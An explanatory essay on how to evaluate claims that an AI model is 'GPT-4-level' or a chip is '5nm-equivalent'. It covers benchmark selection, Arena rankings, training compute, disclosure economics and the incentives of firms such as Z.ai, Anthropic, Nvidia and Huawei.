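# How to judge claims that an AI model or chip matches the leading one

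## What a claim of equivalence says

An equivalence claim is a statement that one system matches another, usually the best of its kind. Two such phrases are common in news about artificial intelligence. A "GPT-4-level" model performs as well as GPT-4, the language model released in March 2023 by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. A "5nm-equivalent" chip comes from a maker that can match the 5-nanometre production of TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea.

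People use both phrases on little evidence. In 2024 an unidentified model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on a public comparison website, and Andrew Gao, an AI researcher at Stanford, agreed with other testers that it was "at least GPT-4 level". The Decoder's *Is OpenAI testing GPT-4.5?* reports that this verdict was based partly on a single Mathematical Olympiad problem, which the model solved on the first try.

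The chip example went worse. When the Chinese company Huawei launched a laptop in May 2025, word spread that its processor came from a new "5nm-equivalent" line at the chipmaker SMIC. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how manufacturers made them, looked inside and found SMIC's older 7nm process, as it announced in *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025). Huawei had not explicitly claimed anything newer. Three weeks earlier, Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider®– Huawei announces 5nm*, a newsletter from the same firm, had treated the 5nm capability as reached, while adding that the real question was how equivalent it was to Western 5nm. (These process nodes are generations of chip manufacturing. Companies name them in nanometres or with labels of their own, such as SMIC's N+2 for its 7nm class and N+3 for the generation after it.)

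### Five parts, often left blank

Hutcheson's question applies to models as much as to chips. A complete equivalence claim has five parts, though people rarely state all of them: the reference system, the dimension on which the two systems are equal, the margin (the largest difference that still counts as equal), the test conditions, and the date.

Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) reports that Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese search company Baidu, told an audience in Beijing in October 2023 that the company's new model "is not inferior in any respect to GPT-4". Li didn't specify a version of GPT-4 or a margin, and the claim covers every ability, so a single counterexample would disprove it. The test was a live demonstration in which Li asked the questions, on topics ranging from buying property to a martial-arts novel. That June, Baidu had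 claimed that an earlier version beat GPT-4 on several Chinese-language abilities, citing a state newspaper's test. This narrower claim is easier to check, regardless of how reliable the newspaper is.

Huawei made a better claim in May 2026, when it predicted that by 2031 its high-end chips would have a transistor density "equivalent to 14 Å (1.4 nm) processes" (Huawei, 2026). It gave a date and a clear measure, the number of transistors that fit in a given area, but left open whose 1.4nm process it meant, how close would count as equivalent, and who would measure it. The date matters because TSMC aims to mass-produce at 1.4nm from 2028, as Quartz (2026) noted, so even if Huawei fully succeeds, its match would come three years late.

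Some claims give only a margin, without saying what was measured. The summary of China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries' top models at "around 3 percent". That could mean three points on an exam, three percent fewer votes from users or three percent less work done, which are very different gaps.

### What "GPT-4-level" can mean

The dimension of comparison causes most of the trouble, because there are at least four reasonable choices, and a model can match the leading model on one but not on another.

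The oldest of these comparisons use exam scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed the model around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but described it as less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios. Most later comparisons use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Quite small models can do well on these. Microsoft's Phi-4, from December 2024, outscored GPT-4o, a later member of the GPT-4 family and a model used to help train it, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The same *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) shows that it did worst on short factual questions, a reading test and a test of following instructions exactly. Microsoft measured several of the scores with a harness from OpenAI, which is software that fixes the prompts, the randomness of the output and the method for extracting the final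 answer. For more complicated tests, the harness also sets the model's tools, memory and budget, and changing it can change the score.

A claim of equivalence can also refer to user preference. The website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and records which one they prefer. *What's up with Llama 3?*, by Dunlap, Frick and colleagues, reports that Meta's Llama 3-70B rose to the top of the site's English ranking in spring 2024, based on more than 50,000 such contests. Llama 3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, while a closed model such as GPT-4 is available only through its owner's service. Arena broke down Llama's contests against five leading models, three of them versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama won on brainstorming and creative writing but lost on mathematics and coding. As the prompts got harder, its win rate against the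 top three models fell from at least 50 percent to about 40 percent. By this measure, Llama 3-70B matched GPT-4 at writing a short story but not at solving a hard coding problem.

A third reading concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The research group Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. The table gives both figures for GPT-4 and for some models that people have compared, or might compare, with it.

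| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 121.7 | 118.4–125.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | no estimate | 117.3 | 113.5–120.6 |
| Llama 3-70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 122.5 | 120.4–126.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 127.5 | 124.3–131.5 |
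| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 9.3 × 10²³ | 131.0 | 127.8–135.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 | 129.4–139.0 |

Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, is GPT-4-level in both score and compute. DeepSeek-V3, from China, has a higher score with less than a sixth of the compute, and Phi-4 beats the original GPT-4 with less than a twentieth. Judged by compute alone, those two would rank far below GPT-4. The Decoder reported that Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was about as good as the first GPT-4 in Arena's votes at roughly a tenth of the price. On Epoch's index, however, its whole interval lies below GPT-4's.

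One weakness of the index is that it mixes results from tests that Epoch ran with self-reported results, which are scores that a system's developer measured and published. An independent result comes from someone else, ideally someone who tested every model in the same way.

A claim of equivalence can also be about usefulness at work, which is what most buyers want to know about and the hardest of the four to score. *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken* (Willison, March 2024) counted four new models from four vendors near or above GPT-4, relying on "vibes" as well as benchmarks. Such impressions can catch what benchmarks miss. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan describes how Google's PaLM scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, against 65 percent for an older OpenAI model, code-davinci-002. But the OpenAI model was much better at coding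 and mathematics, and it improved when users let it work through a problem in steps, which PaLM often did not. Chan, a safety researcher who works on evaluating models, used the OpenAI model to help write research code. People generally came to see PaLM as the worse model for most purposes, despite its higher exam score.

### Why the phrase wears out

OpenAI kept releasing new versions of GPT-4. As the table shows, the June 2023 version scores about four points lower on Epoch's index than the March version. Llama 3-70B's point estimate falls between them, although the intervals overlap enough that neither difference means much. Later versions of GPT-4 did better. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place in Arena's votes in March 2024, an updated GPT-4 Turbo took it back within weeks.

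According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until the release of Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. No model since has led for nearly as long. OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, and the 17 models that led between GPT-4 and June 2026 held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* notes that the difference can be read as a sign of how exceptional GPT-4 was or of how much fiercer the competition became.

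The 352-day figure is slightly uncertain. Epoch counts any rise in the best score as a change of leader, and Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by only about one point (126.9 to 125.8), well within the uncertainty. Epoch also has no score for GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, so its comparison is between Opus and the original GPT-4 from March 2023. If Epoch had scored Turbo, the date of the change or the new leader might have been different. These caveats don't change the broad finding that the lead lasted about a year.

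The top score on the index has since risen a long way. Globaia's chart, which uses Epoch's recalculated scores, shows 122 for GPT-4 and 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. In 2023, "GPT-4-level" meant that a model was at the frontier, among the most capable systems in existence. By August 2025, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5 nano, scored about 15 points higher than the original GPT-4. "Frontier-level" also changes meaning, several times a year if each leader lasts seven weeks, and people who use the phrase seldom mention whether they are counting unreleased models.

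### Four ways for the figure to mislead

When an equivalence claim does include a number, that number can be false. A true number can also mislead if it was cherry-picked, measured under unequal conditions, or attributed to the wrong model or chip.

Plainly false figures seem to be the rarest problem. Chan calls outright fraud uncommon and considers specific benchmark claims "almost always correct", even where the headline is misleading. Errors in the surrounding text are easier to find. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Model GLM-5.2 Poses Challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) credited a new model from the Chinese company Z.ai with outperforming "leading American systems like MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro", both of which are Chinese. Contamination, the presence of test tasks or answers in a model's training data, is harder to classify because the developer did get the score, but some of it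 reflects memorization rather than the ability readers expect it to measure.

Selective reporting can make a claim of equivalence misleading even when every reported result is accurate. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, it showed results on six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse on the other four, but hasn't established that it did. Journalists also select results. In July 2026, O'Brien (2026), in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*, described the open-weight model Kimi K3 as apparently catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT. The only measurement in the story was Kimi K3's first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Arena's chief executive expected more results to point the same way, while the analyst Patrick Moorhead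 called the response an "overreaction". First place in one kind of coding isn't enough evidence to determine which of them was right.

The GPT-4o announcement also compared scores obtained under unequal conditions. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7 percent on MMLU for its new model, which it had prompted to reason in steps. The rival scores beside it came from tests without that prompt. GPT-4o scored 87.2 percent when tested the same way as the others. This reduces its lead over Claude 3 Opus, which scored 86.8 percent, from 1.9 points to 0.4, a difference Chan thinks probably doesn't mean very much. OpenAI's caption disclosed the prompt used for GPT-4o, but not that the other models were tested without it.

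The last problem is that a name can suggest something other than what was tested or claimed. In April 2025 Meta entered a model in Arena's ranking as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The votes were real, but Meta had customised this version to please human voters, and people who downloaded the ordinary Llama 4 Maverick got a different model. Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Huawei's 1.4nm forecast was also misread. The forecast was of equivalent density, but Fortune (2026), reporting a jump of more than 18 percent in SMIC's shares, considered what it would mean if Huawei could "make 1.4nm semiconductors", which is a different achievement. Huawei's method is to stack circuits vertically, and Epoch AI describes the company's underlying processes as still stuck at the 5–7nm class.

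### Too high or too low, one's own or a rival's

Most of the examples so far make a system look better than it is, but the same faults can make one look weaker. After GPT-4's release, OpenAI ran a trial to see whether the model helped people plan a biological weapon. It divided the task into five stages and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan objects that OpenAI treated the stages as five unrelated tests, and so applied a correction that made the threshold for significance five times stricter, when they were parts of one task. Adding the stages' results together showed a significant benefit for participants who already had expertise. If Chan is right, OpenAI understated its own model's dangerous ability, on which a developer would want a low score.

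Claims about a rival's system can also overstate or understate its performance. Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3 Opus made the rival look weaker than it was by comparing Opus with GPT-4's scores from March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo was already available and did better than Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan could find both results. Chan doesn't think Anthropic acted unreasonably, and still rates Opus slightly ahead from experience of using the models.

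David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said in mid-2026 that a foreign model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was on par with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether that is true depends on which models he meant. GLM-5.2 scores 152.7 on Epoch's index, about a point below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and more than eight points below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released one week before GLM-5.2 came out.

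## What theory predicts when the claimant gains from being believed

People who claim that a system matches the leading one usually know more about it than their audience does, and they often gain if the audience believes them. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, mostly with salesmen, company managers and expert advisers in mind. In their models, how much the audience learns depends most on whether it can check what it hears. It also depends on whether the audience knows what other evidence the speaker has, and whether the speaker will need its trust again.

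### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener can't verify it. "Our model is at the frontier" usually qualifies. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a Sender who knows some quantity and a Receiver who has to act without knowing it, where the two would prefer somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the Sender reveals which of several ranges the quantity falls in, and nothing more exact. Under some further assumptions, the Receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.)

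Suppose a model is between 0 and 20 points behind the leader, with every gap equally likely, and the developer wants people to think the gap is 2 points smaller than it is. Exact figures are useless here, because the developer would subtract 2 points, the audience would add them back, the developer would subtract more, and so on. But two vague phrases can still be informative. "Close" comes to mean 0 to 14 points behind, and "well behind" means 14 to 20. An audience that hears "close" assumes a gap of 7 points, the middle of the range, and one that hears "well behind" assumes 17.

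The phrases stay informative because a developer with a bad model wants to exaggerate only slightly. If its model is 16 points behind, it would like people to believe 14. "Well behind" leaves them 3 points away from that and "close" leaves them 7 away, so the honest phrase suits the developer better. At a true gap of 14, the developer would like people to believe 12, and both phrases miss that by 5 points, so the boundary between the two phrases falls at 14.

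As the developer's bias grows, "close" covers a wider range of gaps. If the developer wants people to think the gap is 3 points smaller than it is, "close" covers gaps of up to 16 points. At a bias of 5 points, it covers the whole range, and the audience learns nothing. The audience also learns nothing, whatever the numbers, from a developer who gains from every extra point of reputation without limit, because that developer would never choose the less flattering phrase.

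Most false claims do hurt the speaker somehow, for example through a lawsuit or an embarrassed research team. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers this middle ground, where bigger lies hurt the speaker more. Low-quality speakers may exaggerate, but by a predictable amount, so listeners can work out their true quality. High-quality speakers make the same claims as one another, so listeners can't tell exactly how good each one is. If developers behave like this, a modest claim such as "nearly as good as last year's best model" is fairly informative, while three developers who each say that they match the best model could have models that differ noticeably in quality.

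### Results that anyone can check

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers a seller who can stay silent but can't lie, because buyers can check any statement afterwards at no cost. In its example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. A seller who says "There are at least six apples in the box" must have exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Since buyers reason this way, the seller does best to state the true number. The argument holds even for a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with before and never will again.

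Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data he has about a product but can't misreport any. Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman shows everything.

If this described AI announcements, they would need little policing. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o with results on six of the ten benchmarks that Anthropic had used, readers would have assumed that the other four scores were terrible, and OpenAI would have published them to prove otherwise. But that inference is unfair if OpenAI never ran those four tests, and readers couldn't know whether it had. Milgrom says explicitly that the buyer must, in effect, be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

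The claim also has to be specific enough to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which can't be checked because it isn't clear what "best" means. "Frontier-level" has the same problem, and so does any equivalence claim that leaves out the reference system or the margin.

Grossman suggests that a guarantee can take the place of proof when buyers can't verify quality. Lawyers can't easily demonstrate how good they are, but anyone can understand the offer "Pay me $1,000 if I lose and $10,000 if I win." As in the apple-box example, buyers can then assume the worst about a seller who could offer a full guarantee and doesn't. A developer could promise refunds if an independent tester found its model more than two points behind the leader. A promise to refund customers whose own projects failed would work less well, because Grossman's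 main model assumes that buyers can't affect whether the product fails, and what people get out of a language model depends a lot on how they use it.

### When outsiders don't know which tests exist

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sit on information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company goes on to earn. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news. (A benchmark score might change earnings, by changing sales, but the reasoning carries over.)

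Suppose there are 120 developers whose models are spread evenly between 0 and 20 points behind the leader. Ninety have run a test that measures the gap exactly, and thirty haven't. If all 120 had run it and everyone knew, they would all publish, as in the apple example. But here the audience can't tell a developer with a bad result from one with no result, so the tested developers with the worst results stay silent. These are the thirty that are more than about 13.3 points behind, and their average gap is 16.7 points. The thirty untested developers are also silent, and their average gap is 10 points. An audience that understands all this assumes that a silent developer is 13.3 points behind, the average of the two groups. A developer that is 19 points behind therefore looks almost six points better by staying silent.

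A developer can also publish some results and withhold others. Milgrom analysed a version of this in which a buyer has time to look at only a few pieces of a salesman's data. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The buyer isn't fooled, because they know how many pieces of data there are. Milgrom mentioned the case where the buyer can't verify that number, but didn't explore it.

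This is the usual case for AI models, and it can hide a real deficit. Suppose a developer runs 10 benchmarks. Its model trails the leader by 5 points on average, and the gap has a standard deviation of 6 points across benchmarks. If the gaps are independent and normally distributed, about two-thirds of them should fall between 11 points behind and 1 point ahead, and the best four should average about 5.4 points (0.89 standard deviations) above the mean. A developer that publishes only those four can expect to report an average lead of about 0.4 points.

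The four published gaps would typically be about +4, +1, −1 and −3. Each is accurate, and together they look like an honest comparison of two evenly matched models, with the developer's own model losing twice.

The result depends heavily on how many tests the developer ran:

| Tests run | Best four, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected gap, best four shown | Expected gap, worst four shown |
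|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.29 | −3.3 points | −6.7 points |
| 10 | 0.89 | +0.4 points | −10.4 points |
| 20 | 1.33 | +3.0 points | −13.0 points |

With five tests, the developer can drop only its worst result, and its model still looks clearly behind. With twenty, the same model appears to beat the leader by 3 points. A reader who sees only the four published scores can't tell how the model really compares with the leader. An average lead of 0.4 points is the expected result for a model that is 5 points behind and took ten tests, for one that is 7.6 points behind and took twenty, and for one that is 0.4 points ahead and took only four.

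The example's result depends on its assumptions. If the gap varied by only 3 points from test to test, the model would still be 2.3 points behind on its best four of ten. The developer would also gain less from choosing among ten tests of similar skills than among ten unrelated ones, because results on similar tests tend to rise and fall together.

It also matters why the gap varies. If the variation is luck, rerunning the same four tests would show the model about 5 points behind. If it reflects real strengths, the model does match the leader on those four tasks, which is useful to a buyer who needs only those tasks. The error would then be to conclude from the four results that the model matches the leader overall.

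This can happen without any intent to mislead. Milgrom's paper also covers the winner's curse. Bidders for an oil tract are more likely to win when they overestimate its value, so even bidders whose estimates are right on average tend to overvalue the tracts they win. News about AI can be similar. If twenty developers each publish one honest but imprecise score, reporters will write about the one closest to the leader's, and that score is probably too high.

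### Honesty as an investment

So far the speaker has had only one announcement to make, but developers make many, and people may ignore the next claim from a developer they have caught exaggerating. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show reliability only through actions, and so benefits from building a record of accurate and valuable information. In some situations, though, Sobel's theory predicts that the person will gain by using the trust this record has earned to deceive.

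Suppose a developer's credibility is worth $50 million in future sales, and a false claim has a 50 percent chance of exposure. The expected cost of lying is $25 million. The developer won't exaggerate about an ordinary release if that would bring in only $10 million, but it will exaggerate just before a share sale if that would bring in $100 million. Its honest record on ordinary releases is therefore weaker evidence than people might hope that its most important announcement is true, and a developer that was planning ahead could have built that record so that people would believe the exaggeration.

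The risk to a developer's reputation also depends on whether others can find out that its claim is false. If it claims 85 percent on a named benchmark and the true figure is 70, another lab can expose the false claim within days. A vague claim to be "among the best" has almost no chance of being exposed, so it puts the developer's reputation at almost no risk.

Some announcements are promises about the future, such as Huawei's forecast of chips with the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) studied a patient player who announces an intended action to a series of short-term partners but may not carry it out. The patient player can secure a high payoff from a reputation for honesty if the partners are unsure which actions are currently feasible. Without that uncertainty, the payoff may be low.

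Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people protect their credibility. In *Fool Me Once*, Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020) set up a joint venture in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns, and often stood to gain more than the followers if everyone invested. The leader could advise them to invest but couldn't prove that it was a good idea. Leaders held back some advice that might have made them money, to keep their followers' trust.

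Wanting to be seen as well informed, as distinct from honest, can make someone report less accurately. In an experiment in *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022), a reporter received private information and sent a message to an evaluator, who later saw the truth and judged how well informed the reporter had been. Misreporting was widespread, even where truthful reporting could have been an equilibrium. The reporter resembles an industry analyst more than a developer. An analyst with nothing to sell may still shade a judgement about whether a model or chip matches the leading one, to look like an expert.

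### Claims that make a system look weak

The same reasoning applies to a speaker who wants a system to look weak. If nobody can check it, "we are years behind" is as much cheap talk as "we are level". If officials know that a developer has tested its model for dangerous abilities and it publishes nothing, they should assume that the results were alarming. If they don't know which tests it ran, it can show them the worst four results of ten and appear 10.4 points behind when the true gap is 5. Two speakers with the same ten results and opposite motives could therefore publish averages almost 11 points apart using only true figures. Someone criticizing a rival's system can pick its worst four results as easily as its developer can pick the best four.

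Listeners give extra weight to a claim against the speaker's own interest, and Milgrom's definition of good news helps to explain why. It compares the probability of hearing the news at one level of quality with the probability of hearing it at a lower level. The larger the ratio of the first probability to the second, for any two levels, the more favourable the news. News that is equally likely at every level is neutral and should change nobody's mind. A boast that every developer would make, whether or not it was true, is neutral in this sense.

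Imagine 100 developers whose models match the leader and 100 whose models don't. All of them would like to claim a match. Suppose 90 of the first group and 60 of the second do. Of the 150 that claim a match, 90 (60 percent) are right, which is only a little better than the 50 percent a listener would have guessed beforehand. Of the 50 that say they are behind, 40 (80 percent) are right. Saying so is stronger evidence because few developers would say it if it weren't true.

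An admission of being behind stops being strong evidence if the speaker has a second audience. A chipmaker might tell customers that its process matches the leader's and tell its government that it is years behind and needs a subsidy. The second statement is a request for money, but it sounds like a reluctant confession to someone who thinks of the company as a seller. If developers had a similar motive, many more of those that are level would say they were behind, and the 80 percent in the example would fall. The strength of the evidence depends on what the speaker stands to gain from the audience the statement was meant for.

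When both audiences hear the same statement, the two motives conflict. A company that says in public that it matches the leader may win customers but lose the subsidy. If the stakes are about equal, it has less reason to misstate its position in either direction than it would in separate private meetings. If one audience matters far more, the statement is no more credible than if that audience alone had heard it.

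An admission can also be smaller than it looks. If a developer says it is "at most six months behind", Grossman's apple argument suggests reading this as exactly six months, since a developer only four months behind would have said four. That holds only if someone can check the figure. If nobody can, the real lag may be twelve months. Other admissions do the speaker no harm because the facts were about to come out anyway or because buyers don't care about them. By Sobel's reasoning, a few harmless admissions could even help a speaker build trust before a large exaggeration.

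### Real audiences are less wary

Many people are less suspicious than the disclosure models assume. In those models, listeners assume the worst about anything missing, so senders should disclose nearly everything. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a laboratory game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld.

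The researchers also asked the players what they believed. How much the senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. So the senders seem to have understood that receivers were credulous and acted on it.

The example of the 120 developers shows how this makes the problem worse. A wary audience assumes that a silent developer is 13.3 points behind, and thirty developers hide bad results. If the audience instead reads nothing into silence, it assumes that a silent developer is 10 points behind, the overall average. Every tested developer more than 10 points behind then does better by keeping quiet, so forty-five hide their results. The silent developers are in fact 13 points behind on average, so the audience overrates them by 3 points. It also sees fewer results than a wary audience would.

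Real speakers also differ from the theory, but in the opposite direction. Cheap-talk theory assumes that people say whatever benefits them most, but Chung and Harbaugh studied recommendations from biased experts and found that most of their subjects had some limited aversion to lying. If developers' staff are like these subjects, outright false scores should be less common than the theory implies. But an aversion to lying does little to prevent selective reporting, because someone who would never invent a benchmark score can publish only the best four of ten without feeling dishonest.

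Chung and Harbaugh conclude that telling the audience about an expert's incentives can improve communication but doesn't guarantee unbiased advice. Readers of an AI announcement already know that the developer wants to sell its model. How many tests the developer ran is much harder to find out, and in the selection example that number determined whether a model looked 3.3 points behind or 3 points ahead.

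Jin and colleagues found that receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. In a laboratory, an experimenter can show players the hidden information after each round, so they learn what silence tends to mean. People who read about AI seldom get such feedback. They see the four published scores and never discover what the developer left out unless someone else runs the other six tests.

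## Who gains from a high or a low estimate

People most familiarly gain by exaggerating their own product, but they can also gain by making it look weak, or by making a rival's look strong or weak. Public statements from 2025 and 2026 include examples of all four. If a claim is wrong, the motive behind it suggests whether the estimate is too high or too low, but having a motive doesn't make a claim false.

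### Making one's own model look strong

Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, shows the motive clearly because its shares have a daily price. The company was formerly called Zhipu AI and is listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology. It needed money, having lost about 2.4 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025. Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut* reports that its listing on 8 January 2026 raised more than $550 million and that it ended the day worth $7.4 billion. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, puts its value at $7 billion at listing and about $65 billion on 17 July, and mentions plans for a second listing in Shanghai. That July value was more than 600 times Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, so investors were paying mostly for what they expected of later models.

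A good comparison with American models can be worth a lot to a company such as Z.ai. Chang and Feng report in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion* that its shares rose as much as 42 percent one Monday morning in June 2026, after its new model, GLM-5.2, came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in Arena's ranking for front-end coding. If the company was worth about HK$1 trillion ($128 billion) at the peak that morning, its value had risen by roughly $38 billion, or more than 350 times its 2025 revenue. Arena, not Z.ai, produced the ranking, and other news may have contributed to the rise. CAISI's July figure for the company's market value is only about half the June one, so either much of the gain didn't last or the two figures count the shares differently.

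In its results for 2025, Z.ai (Knowledge Atlas) told shareholders that commercial value equals the "upper bound of intelligence" multiplied by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that customers use. In this formula, the upper bound of intelligence determines how much a developer can charge.

The company's launch announcements usually compare its models with American ones. In July 2025 it said GLM-4.5 matched or beat Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on several benchmarks (VentureBeat, 2025) and ranked third overall across twelve. Two months later, a press release carried by Barchart described GLM-4.6 as "on par with" Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight benchmarks. A month after the listing, the company called GLM-5's coding scores comparable to Claude Opus 4.5's, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5*. In June 2026 it described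 GLM-5.2 as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8", whereas CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

The claims for GLM-4.6 looked weaker in the details. Z.ai ran 74 practical coding tests and announced that the model had "surpassed" Claude Sonnet 4. The Decoder reported that, by the company's own figures, the model won 48.6 percent of its head-to-head comparisons with Sonnet 4, which would be 36 wins out of 74. That could put it ahead or slightly behind, depending on how many of the other 38 were ties. The model also still trailed Sonnet 4.5 at writing code, so the "on par" claim didn't hold for the skill Z.ai was promoting most.

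Hong Kong law makes people liable for untrue statements in a prospectus, so what Z.ai told investors before the listing is a useful comparison with these announcements. It said that GLM-4.5 had scored 63.2 over twelve benchmarks, on which competing models scored between 46.3 and 65.0. It named all twelve and gave separate scores for three categories, and at least one competitor did better in each category. It credited the ranking to a consulting firm, Frost & Sullivan. The summary for investors didn't name Claude or Gemini. For GLM-4.6, it cited a first place in the world for coding on a site called CodeArena in November 2025, rather than claiming that the model was on par with Claude.

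These statements are easier to check than the launch claims but no more modest, since claiming to be first is a bigger boast than claiming to match the leader. A company has good reason to prefer claims it can document when it could be held liable for them, though investors and programmers want different information anyway.

 

Z.ai doesn't always claim to match the leading model. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it published a score of 28.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of complex computer tasks, against 42.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Yicai Global's *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models* also gives the previous GLM model's score, 4.6 percent. By publishing results that put it behind Claude, Z.ai could also show that its own score had risen sixfold.

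American developers want customers and investors too, and one way to advertise a model's strength is to call it dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model to selected companies at a higher price than its earlier models. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected reactions from China, where few commentators loudly doubted the claims but several noticed the commercial benefit to Anthropic. One writer for entrepreneurs wrote that "collecting protection money makes money too". Another thought Anthropic was really concerned about safety but also interested in pricing power ahead of a possible share listing.

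Anthropic had a financial reason to call Mythos Preview exceptional, but the claim held up fairly well. CAISI later ran ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, well ahead of the next best model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 40.7 percent. On a second hacking test, GPT-5.5 did slightly better, with 70.5 percent to Mythos Preview's 65.6 percent.

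### Huawei's chips and the H200 decision

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, had a reason to make a competitor look strong, because US export controls were keeping Nvidia out of China. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that China would probably be a $50 billion market within two or three years. Fortune (2025) adds that Nvidia had recently announced a $5.5 billion hit from blocked sales.

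On 28 May Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, spent much of an earnings call arguing that Washington should ease its export controls. In a Bloomberg interview the same day, republished by TechCentral, he called Huawei "quite formidable". Wccftech's *NVIDIA's CEO Confirms Huawei's "CloudMatrix" AI Cluster Now Competes With Grace Blackwell* quotes him as saying that, to the best of Nvidia's understanding at the time, Huawei's technology was "probably comparable to an H200". The H200 had been Nvidia's leading chip until a few months earlier. If Chinese companies could buy something equally good from Huawei, the controls were reducing Nvidia's sales without denying China much.

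Thirteen days later, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, that the United States had exaggerated his company's achievements. He said "Huawei is not that great" and "Our single chip is still behind the US by a generation." StratNews Global describes these as the first comments by Ren or Huawei on the company's advanced chipmaking.

Ren had reasons to sound modest. AFP's *Huawei founder says chips still lag 'one generation' behind US* (2025) notes that a month earlier Washington had warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. A company that seems less threatening may attract fewer restrictions. But Huawei also wants to sell those chips, and calling them a generation behind doesn't help sales. Ren limited the damage by conceding only that individual chips were weaker and adding that Huawei could compensate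 by connecting many of them. According to Ma (2025), in *Huawei founder remains optimistic despite US curbs*, he also said Huawei had no need to worry about chips.

Huang's and Ren's estimates were nearly the same, though the two men sounded as if they disagreed. A chip comparable to the H200 was about one generation behind Blackwell, Nvidia's newest, which is where Ren placed Huawei. Because they had opposite motives, their agreement makes the estimate more believable than either man's word alone, though it is still loose because "a generation" isn't a measurement.

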